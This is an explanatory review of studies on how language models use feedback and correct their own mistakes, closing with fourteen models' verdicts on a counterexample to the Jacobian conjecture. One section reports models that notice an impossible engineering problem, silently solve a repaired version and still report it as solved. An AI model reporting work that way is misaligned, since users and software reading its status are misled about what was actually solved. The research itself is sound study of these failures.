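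On GPQA questions still unsolved after ten attempts, the model kept to a few wrong options even with extra randomness and its earlier verdicts in the prompt, though the researchers don't point this out. Each question has four options, only three of them wrong, so at least seven of the ten attempts repeated an earlier choice. Under the selection rule, a repeat could happen only when each of the 25 answers either was one the feedback had already rejected or contained no readable option.

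### What might cause it

Confidence is the explanation with the most support. The paper's first version ruled it out, but the published version of *Feedback Friction* reverses that conclusion and reports that high confidence predicts resistance. The researchers measured confidence by semantic entropy. They sampled 50 answers to the same prompt, grouped those with the same final answer, and estimated the probability Pᵢ of each group. The entropy is

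H = −Σ Pᵢ log Pᵢ.

If all 50 answers agree, H is 0. If they split evenly between two answers, H is about 0.69, and it rises further as the answers spread out. The researchers then looked at the improvement rate,

(final accuracy − initial accuracy) / (1 − initial accuracy),

which is the share of initial errors that the model repaired. It was close to zero on questions with the lowest entropy and between 0.4 and 0.8 on questions with higher entropy.

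This result is weaker than it seems, for two reasons. The prompt for the 50 answers already contained the feedback, so low entropy partly restates what it is supposed to explain, which is why the model repeats its answer regardless of the feedback. Retries also help an uncertain model by luck. If each reply has a 10% chance of being right, at least one of ten independent tries will be right 65% of the time, even if the feedback has no effect.

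The researchers also tested whether familiarity with a subject makes a model resist feedback. They compared Llama 3.3's results on PopQA with the number of Wikipedia page views for the people and things in each question, and found no consistent pattern. The number of reasoning steps a problem needs was also almost unrelated to resistance.

The three Llama models generally did not fail on the same questions. In decimal multiplication, at least one of them failed on 141 of the 450 problems, but all three failed on only one, about as many as chance would produce. The overlap was greater on AIME, where at least one model failed on 14 problems and all three failed on five. Independent errors would have produced about one shared failure. Some AIME problems were probably too hard for all three models, which again suggests inability.

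The researchers also asked the models whether they understood the feedback and whether they would update their view. More than 95% of the replies to each question were yes, but the models then failed to make the change. Like the apologies in Alnasser and colleagues' experiment, these replies are poor evidence of what a model will do next.

A model may also repeat an error because the error is in its prompt. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested this with six small models acting as agents, which carry out tasks by calling external tools. Once the transcript included a failed call and its error message, all six became more likely to write exactly the same call again. On average, the log-probability of the call rose by 17.38, which multiplies its probability by about 35 million. The starting probability was close to zero, so a more useful figure is how often the model's next output was the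 failed call, which rose from 0% to 19% of cases.

Most of the effect remained when a neutral message replaced the error report. The models were therefore mainly copying text already in the prompt, and whatever they understood of the error message was not enough to stop them. Such copying is a different explanation from confidence in the answer or inability to find a better one. It could contribute to the results of *Feedback Friction*, where the prompt lists every failed attempt. A separate experiment, Self-Correction Bench, tests whether it matters who appears as the author of the error.

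A test could separate the explanations by giving a model the question and the feedback in a new chat, without its old answers. If the model solved the problem there but not when it could see its old answers, inability couldn't be the reason it failed. If it failed both times, the feedback was probably not enough for it.

### Retries and training to look for alternatives

Some retries succeed by luck, so an experiment on feedback also needs a control without feedback. *Feedback Friction* has a partial control, in which the model is told only that its answer is wrong and gets the same number of attempts. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) used a stricter one with very small code models, of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. It compared several kinds of feedback with sampling new programs, on tasks where an initial pool of attempts contained no working program. When the models could write the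 same total amount of text, no kind of feedback did better than new samples. Models this small may be unable to use a detailed correction, so the result doesn't carry over directly to Claude or the larger Llamas.

Training offers another way to tell whether a model is resisting feedback or can't solve the problem. If a model does better on retries after training that teaches it no mathematics, it must already have been able to solve some of the problems it was failing. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) reports a test close to this.

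Researchers adapted a 1960 psychology experiment by Peter Wason for language models. The participant sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, that fit a hidden rule, and tries to discover the rule by proposing other triples and being told whether they fit. Someone who suspects "even numbers rising by two" may propose 8, 10, 12 and learn that it fits, which doesn't disprove the guess. Proposing 1, 2, 3 is a better test. The true rule is any three increasing numbers, so this triple also fits, which shows that the guess is wrong. Wason took people's preference for triples that fit their own guess as a sign of confirmation bias.

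Jhaveri and colleagues found the same preference in language models from several families, and those with a stronger preference tended to find the rule less often. Models did better when the prompt told them to pick a property of the last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. With this prompt, Qwen3-32B found the rule in 61% of games instead of 41% when it reasoned at length before answering. It also proposed 54 triples that contradicted its current guess for every 100 that fitted it, up from 14.

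The researchers then trained two Qwen3 models on test proposals that the same models had written under this prompt, so that the models would behave this way without it. Finally, they gave the models competition math problems. After a wrong answer, they told the model only that it was wrong and gave it up to five more tries.

| Model | AIME 2025, original | AIME 2025, trained | BeyondAIME, original | BeyondAIME, trained |
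|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33% | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73% | 80% | 52% | 54% |

The smaller model's gains were statistically significant on both tests, but the larger model's were not significant on either. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the smaller model went from solving 10 to solving 18. The reported p-value of 0.0386 corresponds to ten problems that only the trained version solved and two that only the original solved. For the larger model, those numbers are four and two.

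Games about number rules teach little competition mathematics, so the smaller model's gain suggests that some of its failed retries came from sticking to one approach. But the scores include the first attempt, so the trained model could also have finished higher by doing better from the start. The training may also have taught it to reason for longer. The result supports the view that resistance to feedback partly explains one small model's failures, but does not show how much.

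### Errors that models readily fix

In September 2026, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* reported that models used feedback far more successfully than they had in *Feedback Friction*. The researchers took answers that OpenAI's o3 had given to 500 difficult questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic. Google's Gemini 3 Flash made four copies of each answer and put one small error in each copy, such as reversing cause and effect, leaving out an essential detail, swapping one name for another or flipping a condition in a program. Gemini also wrote simulated user feedback at three levels of detail, from a bare statement that the answer was wrong to an explanation of how to fix it.

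With feedback, Gemini 3 Flash repaired 95.6% of the damaged answers, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B repaired 77.9%. When they were told only to improve the answer, without feedback, they repaired 86.3% and 42.7%. Most of Gemini's score therefore comes from errors it could repair without help. The improvement rate from *Feedback Friction* gives a fairer comparison because it measures the share of errors left without feedback that feedback removes. That share was about 68% for Gemini and about 61% for Qwen, so the two models differ much less in their use of feedback than their raw scores suggest.

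These errors are also easier to repair than those in *Feedback Friction*. The damaged sentence sat inside an otherwise good answer, and the repairing model hadn't produced the error by its own reasoning. A model that has worked through an AIME problem and reached a wrong answer has no sound solution to restore. The 95.6% figure shows that a current model can carry out a clear correction, but the model might still resist corrections to errors it reached by its own reasoning.

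A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was told what each repair should be and judged whether it had succeeded. People checked a sample of these judgments. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real conversations. The study's success rates are therefore much less certain for real conversations than for planted errors.

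The same study suggests that a second model is an unreliable way to spot corrections. The researchers selected cases where the answer written with feedback fixed the error and the one written without it did not. They then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which answer was better, this time without telling it what the error was. It could declare a tie, which counted as a failure. For the planted errors, it chose the corrected answer in 54.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 80.9% of Qwen's. In real conversations, the figures were 34% and 54%.

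A model seems to be worse at judging errors that it can't fix by itself. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's answers, it chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix without help, and 72.2% of the time for errors it needed feedback to fix. A checking model is therefore less reliable on the subtle errors that users most need it to catch.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the full *Feedback Friction* experiment with the leading models of 2026. The nearest equivalent is *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026), which tested GPT-5 and three versions of Gemini 2.5, all released in 2025. A teacher model gave them feedback over several turns on applied mathematics, visual puzzles, competitive programming and a set of hard reasoning tasks. The larger Gemini models generally did better than the smaller ones, but all four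 models failed on many problems even after several turns. The teacher gave away the solution in only about 0.3% of cases, so leaks can't have inflated the scores by much. The researchers deliberately chose hard tasks, and the scores alone don't distinguish problems that were beyond the models from problems where they ignored good advice.

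## The Self-Correction Bench experiment: the same error in the model's own words and in a user's

*Feedback Friction* could only partly separate models that lack the knowledge to correct an error from models that have it and don't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests this distinction more directly, using errors that nobody points out. It places the same wrong text either in a user's message or in the model's own reply, then measures how often the model reaches the right answer. If a model corrects the user's error but not the identical one in its own reply, lack of knowledge can't be the reason.

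### One error in two places

The simplest test asks for 1 + 1. In one version, the user's message contains the question and the sentence "The answer is 3". In Tsui's example, the model objects and gives 2. In the other version, the user's message contains only the question. The software starts the model's reply with "The answer is 3" and lets the model continue. The model ends its turn without adding anything.

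The benchmark has 286 trivial slips like this one. It also has 1,313 school word problems in whose solutions GPT-4.1 planted a mistake, and 448 harder problems with faulty solutions that language models had actually produced. Tsui calls the difference between the two versions the self-correction blind spot:

B = 1 − P(correct | error in own reply) / P(correct | error in user's message).

B is 0 if the model does equally well in both versions, and 1 if it corrects some of the user's errors but none in its own reply. (Tsui also sets it to 0 if the model never corrects the user's.) Llama 3.1 8B, for example, reached the right answer on 65.2% of the word problems when the mistake was in the user's message and on 1.9% when it was in the model's reply. Its blind spot is therefore

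B = 1 − 0.019 / 0.652 = 0.971.

The average over 14 open models was 64.5%. All of the models either had no reasoning training or had their reasoning mode switched off. The table gives their average accuracy on each set of errors. For the last column, Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

| Errors | In the user's message | In the model's reply | In the model's reply, plus "Wait" |
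|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial slips | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Word problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder problems | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Models differed widely around these averages. Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the trivial slips in its own reply, and Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4%. Few commercial models let outsiders write the start of a reply, but two from Anthropic did. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial slips in a user's message and 42.7% in its own reply. Over all three sets, its blind spot was 41.4%, and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku's was 52.5%.

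B is a ratio, so it can be high even when the model corrects few errors in either place. On the harder problems, Llama 3.1 8B has a blind spot of 0.889, but it got only 18.1% of them right when the error was in the user's message, and about 2% when the error was in its own words. Out of 100 such errors, the blind spot accounts for about 16, which the model corrects only in the user's message. It fails to correct about 82 in either place.

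The two versions also differ in whether the model needs to say more, because a user's message calls for a reply, while the model can end its own reply once it contains an answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't vary this separately from apparent authorship, and attributes the effect to the error's role in the conversation rather than to authorship itself.

### Errors that the models made themselves

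Most of the benchmark's errors were not made by the model under test, which might not have made them itself. Tsui therefore also collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented each error in a user's message to the model that had made it. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the errors. Llama 3.1 8B, which had corrected 65.2% of the planted mistakes in word problems, corrected 9.9% of its own errors in one of these collections. That collection includes olympiad problems, but the figure was only 12.4% even without the two hardest sources.

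Tsui treats these percentages as a lower bound on the errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. That bound may be slightly too high, since a model that attempted the question again without seeing its old solution would probably get some of them right. The 64.5% figure therefore shows that a blind spot exists in a controlled setting, but it doesn't measure what share of a model's everyday errors would disappear if the model mistook them for someone else's.

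*Self-Correction Bench* suggests that passing one model's output to a second model as a message may help, because it turns the first model's own error into an external one. The figures for natural errors suggest the benefit is limited if the second model is only a copy of the first. A copy reading the solution in a new chat doesn't have the blind spot, but it has the same gaps in knowledge, and for these small models the gaps seem to matter much more than the blind spot.

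### "Wait" and training on corrections

Adding "Wait" to the end of the faulty text reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. "Wait" doesn't indicate where the error is, so a model that then corrects the error must already have been able to find it.

However, "Wait" hints that something is wrong. Tsui's three sets contain only wrong answers, so they can measure how often the word leads a model to correct a wrong answer (Lee's correction rate), but not how often it would lead a model to abandon a right one (Lee's cave rate).

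Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples developers use to turn a text predictor into an assistant. In five common collections of such examples, the median number of correction words, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on", was zero per example. People who write or rate model answers prefer polished ones, without corrections partway through. In two large collections of text written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

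To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces that contained errors and corrections. The blind spot fell by 76.0% over the three sets. More than 98% of the traces had nothing to do with mathematics, so the training probably taught a habit of correcting errors rather than the skill needed for the problems. The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because training also made the model worse at correcting some of the user's errors. On the word problems, its accuracy with the error in its own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, while its accuracy with the error in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. The blind spot on these problems was therefore 34.7%, but it would have been 44.3% if accuracy on the user's errors had stayed at 65.2%.

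Reasoning models, whose training includes far more self-correction, corrected errors in their own replies almost as often as errors in a user's message, or more often. A 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1 solved 91.6% of the word problems when the error was in its own reply and 88.9% when it was in the user's message. Across the three sets, Qwen3-32B recovered from an average of 4.5% of errors in its own reply with its reasoning mode off and 89.4% with it on. Adding "Wait" with the mode off raised the average from 4.5% to 79.3%.

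### Role and belief inside the model

As a model processes a token, each of its layers updates a long list of numbers, a vector, that represents the token in its context. Tsui recorded this vector at the last token of each error, once with the error in the model's reply and once with it in the user's message. The average difference,

d = (1/N) Σ (h_own − h_user),

is what Tsui calls the conversational-role direction. Subtracting a multiple of d while the model processes an error in its own reply pushes the vector towards the state it would have had if the user had written the text.

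With this push, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the word problems rose from 1.9% to 31.4% at the strongest setting. A random push of the same size gave 2.8%, and a push in the opposite direction gave 0.1%. The direction came from the word problems but generally also worked on the other two sets. At the strongest setting, Llama occasionally wrote the marker that opens a new reply before correcting the error, as if the text before it had been a user's message.

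The role direction explains only part of the blind spot. Llama's 31.4% is still less than half the 65.2% it reached when the error really was in the user's message. "Wait" also hardly moved the vector along d, so it must work in some other way. Tsui ran these internal tests on only two models, with seven and eight billion parameters.

A different internal signal predicts whether a model takes an answer back. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) asked three models of similar size to name, for example, a politician born in New York City. One model answered Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago. The researchers kept only wrong answers that the model could recognise as wrong when asked about the facts separately, for instance where Clinton was born. They then let the model continue its reply after the wrong name and counted how often it retracted the answer, meaning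 that it said unprompted that the answer was wrong. The highest rate was 25.8%, for Llama 3.1 8B on questions of this kind. On questions about the children of lesser-known parents, the three models retracted between 1.5% and 14.8% of their wrong answers.

Yang and Jia tested whether the models represented the name as wrong internally without saying so, or treated it as correct while writing. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal vectors, on right and wrong answers to general knowledge questions from other datasets, and called its output the model's belief in an answer. On the models' own answers, the probe was poor at telling right from wrong but much better at predicting whether the model would retract an answer. The models mostly kept answers with a high belief score, even ones they would have rejected if asked about them separately.

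This seems to conflict with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose classifier often separated a model's right and wrong solutions. But they trained it on the model's own mathematics to detect errors. Activations can contain information about an error without affecting the signal that Yang and Jia measured.

To test whether this signal causes retraction, Yang and Jia took the difference between the average vectors for right and wrong answers and added or subtracted it at the last token of the model's answer. Pushing towards "wrong" made all three models retract more than 70% of their answers, and pushing towards "right" brought retraction close to zero. This did not make the models better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When Yang and Jia combined the push towards "wrong" with a small change described below, Llama retracted 97% of the wrong politicians and writers it had named,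 but only half of the answers it retracted were wrong. Since half of all the answers in the test were wrong, Llama was retracting almost everything.

Part of the effect comes from whether the model keeps writing. Llama stopped directly after the name in 74% of the replies about politicians and similar figures. Pushing it towards "right" raised this to 99%. Pushing it towards "wrong" lowered it to 0.2%, and the model then tended to add details, such as a birthplace, that could expose the mistake. Adding the word "is" after the name, so that the model had to continue, raised retraction from 25.8% to 57.4%, although "is" contains no hint of an error. It made no difference on the questions about parents and children. "Wait" may therefore work partly by keeping the reply open, although "But" and "However" would do that just as well and helped less.

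The belief signal also matters in mathematics, though less clearly. Yang and Jia took word problems in which Llama had made a mistake partway through and applied the push towards "wrong" at that point. The model then reached the right answer in 20% of cases.

### When a model can see its own answer

Kumaran and colleagues' experiment with city latitudes offers an explanation based on confidence. Gemma 3 12B kept its first answer more often when that answer was visible. The difference was largest when the supposed adviser disagreed. The model then changed its answer in 39.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 85.0% when it was hidden. Showing the model its answer, which gave it no new information, left it about 21 percentage points more confident than it should have been.

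Kumaran and colleagues then told the model that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. The effect disappeared, and Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The comparison is close to Tsui's, except that here a statement about who gave the answer made the difference. The result supports the view that apparent authorship matters, beyond the position of the text in the chat.

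Copying is another possible explanation, since *Feedback That Backfires* found that small models tended to repeat a failed call that appeared in their prompt. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by asking Gemma which of two numbers was even, a question it always answered correctly, and showing it the wrong choice as its earlier answer. Gemma abandoned the wrong choice in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when it was shown its real answer, so it was evidently processing the question again. But it kept the obviously wrong answer about a quarter of the time, averaged over the different kinds of advice, so copying may still play some part.

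The researchers suggest that the model uses its earlier answer as a stand-in for the evidence behind it. If so, it counts the same evidence twice, once when it reconsiders the question and again when it sees its earlier answer. A wrong answer would then gain support just because the model had given it. However, the experiment used short multiple-choice questions, whereas a long proof contains many intermediate claims that a model could check individually.

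### From "cannot self-correct" to reasoning models

Researchers used to be more pessimistic about self-correction. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, with no outside information. Accuracy fell for all four models on both of the main tests. After two rounds, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on school word problems, and GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice questions about common sense.

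Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure, but Huang and colleagues found that these gains depended on the answer key. The earlier researchers had used the key to stop the process as soon as the model was right, which kept it from changing correct answers to wrong ones. GPT-3.5's score on the word problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with the key but fell to 74.7% without it.

Review can easily hurt a strong model because the model has many more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. By Lee's formula, accuracy rises only if the correction rate divided by the cave rate, c/k, is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the accuracy before review. For GPT-4, with a = 0.955, the correction rate would have to be more than 21 times the cave rate. Some of the measured losses were small, though. The researchers gave GPT-4-Turbo 200 questions from each test, so its fall from 91.5%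 to 90.0% on the word problems amounts to three questions.

Papers in 2024 still disagreed about whether language models can correct their own answers without external feedback. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) claimed in its title that they can, while *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) summarised the research as showing that models often make their answers worse without such feedback.

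Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, tested whether models correct errors within a single reply, without being asked to review it. They let a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, had another model insert an error, and then let the original model continue. In one problem, Eliza earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for another five. The altered solution used 1.5, which would give $475. Llama 3.3 70B began to calculate with 1.5, then noted that the multiplier in the problem was 1.2 and corrected the overtime rate to $12, which gives the correct total of $460.

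The researchers call this self-correction robust, but for most of their models the figures are mixed. These are the results on school word problems.

| Model | No inserted error | Error inserted in its own solution |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% |
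| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% |

Only R1 stayed near its normal score. The large models without reasoning training recovered in over 40% of cases, more than you would expect from Huang's title, but the smaller ones nearly always carried the error through to the end. Every solution broke off partway and the models had to continue it, so stopping too early can't explain these failures. Silver and colleagues note that their inserted errors may be easier to spot than the ones models make naturally.

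Their results and Tsui's agree more than the titles imply, because both show some ability to self-correct in ordinary models and much more in reasoning models. One exception is QwQ, whose score fell from 66.4% to 24.0% when it had to continue another model's altered solution. The researchers suspect that its self-checking depends on the style of the preceding text.

The claim that language models can't correct their own reasoning is thus out of date for reasoning models, at least for errors of this kind. Neither experiment refutes the finding that asking a model to review its answers can make it change correct ones to wrong ones, because neither asked a model to review correct work. Lee's test did include correct answers, and even the small Qwen3-4B gained accuracy overall when it could write a long enough response.

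### Stating a flaw and reporting a solution

A recent model may find an error and still not act on it. For *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It as Solved*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one problem was sound and the other was made physically impossible by changing a single value or assumption. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt gave no warning that a problem might be flawed.

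In one pair of problems, a beam lies on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. The loads make the left end rise by 3.49 mm. The impossible version includes a gauge reading that puts the same end 2.84 mm lower than before. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading was inconsistent with the rest of the problem, ignored it, gave the solution for a beam that lifts, and reported "solved".

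Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 gave 90 replies to impossible problems, and 12 did not reject the problem. All 12 stated the flaw, and 11 answered a corrected version of the problem. Eight of the 12 came from the beam family, where setting aside one reading is a natural repair, so the pattern may be less common elsewhere. AI raters decided whether a reply had stated the flaw, and no human expert checked them. The researchers did confirm the repairs by comparing the numbers with the known solutions.

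An engineer who read Fable's reply would learn about the bad reading, but software that read only the status would not. In five of the 11 repaired cases, the correction appeared only in the prose, outside the structured part of the answer. A check that compares two models' final answers can miss a warning in the same way.

Older models failed differently. On 14 of the 30 problems, Claude Sonnet 5 made the calculation that revealed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Claude Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in eight of its 23 failures, but in five of those eight it still gave numbers for the impossible situation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 problems.

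The available labels had a large effect. "Cannot solve" is an awkward description of a problem that the model has just repaired and solved. In a later test with four Anthropic models, Yang and Wang replaced it with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Opus 5 then rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 12 under the old labels, and Opus 4.8 also rejected all 30, up from nine. But the number of sound problems solved fell from 24 to 19 for Opus 4.8 and from 29 to 25 for Sonnet 5.5.

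The number of rejections also varied between runs. With the original labels, Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in three earlier runs, but only 12 in the new run a day or so later. The researchers had not changed the prompt and couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or its answers vary that much anyway.

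## Fourteen models and the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

Yang and Wang's mechanics problems tested whether a model would reject a false premise. A short formula posted on social media in July 2026 made it possible to test whether a model would accept a surprising claim that was true. The formula disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939, and anyone who knows some calculus can check it. When the data scientist Max Woolf gave it to 14 language models, seven confirmed the disproof and five rejected it.

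### The conjecture and the map that refutes it

A polynomial map takes n numbers and returns n numbers, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, (x, y) ↦ (x, y + x²) is a polynomial map, and (x, y) ↦ (x, y − x²) undoes it. The Jacobian matrix of a map lists how fast each output changes with each input. Its determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks small volumes around a point. If the determinant isn't zero there, the map is locally invertible, which means different inputs near the point have different outputs, but two inputs that are far apart may still have the same output.

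According to the conjecture, this can't happen if the map is polynomial and its determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. Such a map would always have a polynomial inverse. With one variable this is easy to prove, because a polynomial whose derivative is a non-zero constant has the form ax + b. The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that, over the complex numbers, a polynomial determinant that is never zero must be constant. The conjecture therefore amounts to the claim that a polynomial map that is locally invertible everywhere is invertible as a whole.

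Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 19 July 2026 (20 July in some accounts) that the claim is false for three variables. He credited Claude Fable 5 with work leading to the map and Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago with suggesting the problem. His message on X, which supplied the title of Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, had room for the whole counterexample. The map sends (x, y, z) to (f₁, f₂, f₃), where

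f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0).

In *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said someone had already checked the counterexample in the proof assistant Lean by the time he woke up the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it independently in another proof assistant, Isabelle. Their proof covers all nine entries of the Jacobian matrix, the determinant and the three points. An AI system helped them write the proof, but Isabelle checks every step of the final version.

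Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, constructs others that don't come from simply adding such variables. The two-variable case was still open in November 2026, according to *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026).

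Mathew told Roytburg that one could check the counterexample but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Tao gives one, based on multiplying polynomials. A typical cubic polynomial in two variables s and t is the product of three linear factors, so there are three ways to split it into one linear factor and a quadratic remainder. In his account, each input (x, y, z) represents such a split, with the linear factor xs + (1 + xy)t, and the output lists the coefficients of the product. The output (−1/4, 0, 0) represents

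s²t − t³/4 = t(s − t/2)(s + t/2).

The three points in Alpöge's message are the three choices of linear factor, up to sign. The map is still locally invertible because the linear factor never shares a root with the quadratic factor. If the cubic changes slightly, its roots move only slightly, and it remains clear which one belongs to the linear factor.

### Woolf's two prompts

Woolf sent one query to each of 14 models from different developers, with default settings and no web search. In the query, the user wrote that they thought they had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and gave the map, the determinant and the three points. The models therefore had everything they needed to check the claim, but their training data was unlikely to contain the answer.

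| Response | Models |
|---|---|
| Confirmed the counterexample | GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.7 Max, Muse Spark 1.1, Seed 2.0 Lite |
| Denied it, claiming that the determinant varies | GLM 5.2, Nemotron 3 Ultra, Mercury 2, North Mini Code, Laguna XS 2.1 |
| Asked for more information before giving a verdict | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Reached the length limit without an answer | MiniMax M3 |

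Woolf wrote that he didn't know enough mathematics to find the flaw in the five denials. He knew from the news that they were wrong, but a user in his position a week earlier would have had only the replies to judge by.

In a second prompt, Woolf gave the same formula and claims but said that his cat had produced them by jumping on the keyboard. He reports that the models reached similar conclusions, though the replies he quotes suggest some changes. GLM 5.2 had denied the counterexample, but this time it arrived at a determinant of −2 everywhere, and Woolf describes it as overcoming its doubts. Mercury 2, which had also denied the counterexample, now called the expression "perfectly consistent". If the other models' verdicts stayed the same, the count moved from 7–5 to 9–3 in favor of the counterexample.

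Apart from the cat, the prompts also differ in that the second doesn't mention the Jacobian conjecture, so a model could check the determinant without first being told that the result would settle a famous problem. That may have helped GLM 5.2 and Mercury 2, but each model replied only once to each prompt, so chance could explain the change equally well.

MiniMax M3 did answer the second prompt, but it didn't connect the map to the conjecture. It correctly called the map étale, which here means locally invertible everywhere, but then wrote that several sheets of the map meet at special points, which local invertibility rules out. DeepSeek V4 Pro was favourable but more cautious. It said that the map passed its checks at the points it had tested, and that the discovery would be monumental if the determinant really was constant.

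A model can also deny the counterexample without doing any mathematics. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), John D. Cook describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the announcement, whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before someone found a counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found one and asked for his source. Cook's question didn't include the map, so the model had nothing to calculate and relied on what had been true when its training data was collected. The five models in Woolf's test were given the map and offered a mathematical reason for rejecting it.

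### The three points

At the first point, (0, 0, −1/4), every term that contains x or y vanishes, so f₁ = −1/4 and f₂ = f₃ = 0.

At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2. The outputs are

f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), differs from the second only in the signs of x and y. Changing both signs leaves f₁ unchanged and reverses the signs of f₂ and f₃. Both are zero at the second point, so the output is again (−1/4, 0, 0).

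### The determinant

A symmetry of the map reduces the work. Giving x, y and z the weights 1, −1 and −2 means replacing them with tx, y/t and z/t², where t is any non-zero number. This leaves the products xy and x²z unchanged. It divides every term of f₁ by t² and every term of f₂ by t, and it multiplies every term of f₃ by t.

The replacement multiplies input volumes by t × 1/t × 1/t² = 1/t² and output volumes by 1/t² × 1/t × t = 1/t². These factors cancel, so the determinant is the same at (tx, y/t, z/t²) as at (x, y, z). Setting t = 1/x shows that the determinant at any point with x ≠ 0 equals the determinant at (1, xy, x²z). So it is enough to show that the determinant is −2 whenever x = 1. It is then −2 at every point with x ≠ 0, and also at the points with x = 0, because a polynomial is continuous.

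With x = 1 and u = 1 + y, the entries of the Jacobian matrix are as follows.

| | Change with x | Change with y | Change with z |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 3yu²z + 7y³ + 6y⁴ | 3u²z + 8y + 21y² + 12y³ | u³ |
| f₂ | 3u(1 + 3y)z + 12y² + 18y³ | 6uz + 1 + 24y + 27y² | 3u² |
| f₃ | 2 − 6y − 3z | −3 | −1 |

Adding a multiple of one column to another doesn't change a determinant. Add 2 − 6y − 3z times the last column to the first, and subtract three times the last column from the middle one. The bottom row becomes 0, 0, −1. The top two entries of the first column become

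a = 2 − 12y² − 9y³ − 3u²z

c = 6 − 6y − 18y² − 6uz,

and those of the middle column become −a − u and −c − 2. The determinant of the whole matrix is −1 times the determinant of these four entries:

−[a(−c − 2) − (−a − u)c] = 2a − uc.

The product ac, which contained the only terms in z², has cancelled. Multiplying out what remains gives

2a = 4 − 24y² − 18y³ − 6u²z

uc = 6 − 24y² − 18y³ − 6u²z.

The terms in z and in every power of y are the same in both lines, so the difference is 4 − 6 = −2.

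### Why a few points are not enough

Evaluating the determinant at the three points in the prompt would not have proved this. For example, the polynomial −2 + x(x − 1)(x + 1) equals −2 at all three points, where x is 0, 1 or −1, but equals 4 when x = 2. The outputs have degrees 7, 6 and 4, so the determinant could have degree up to 6 + 5 + 3 = 14. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 679 coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them must be zero for the determinant to be constant. Tao uses a rougher bound of 18 on the degree, which gives 1,329 such coefficients, although the figure in his post is 1,299.

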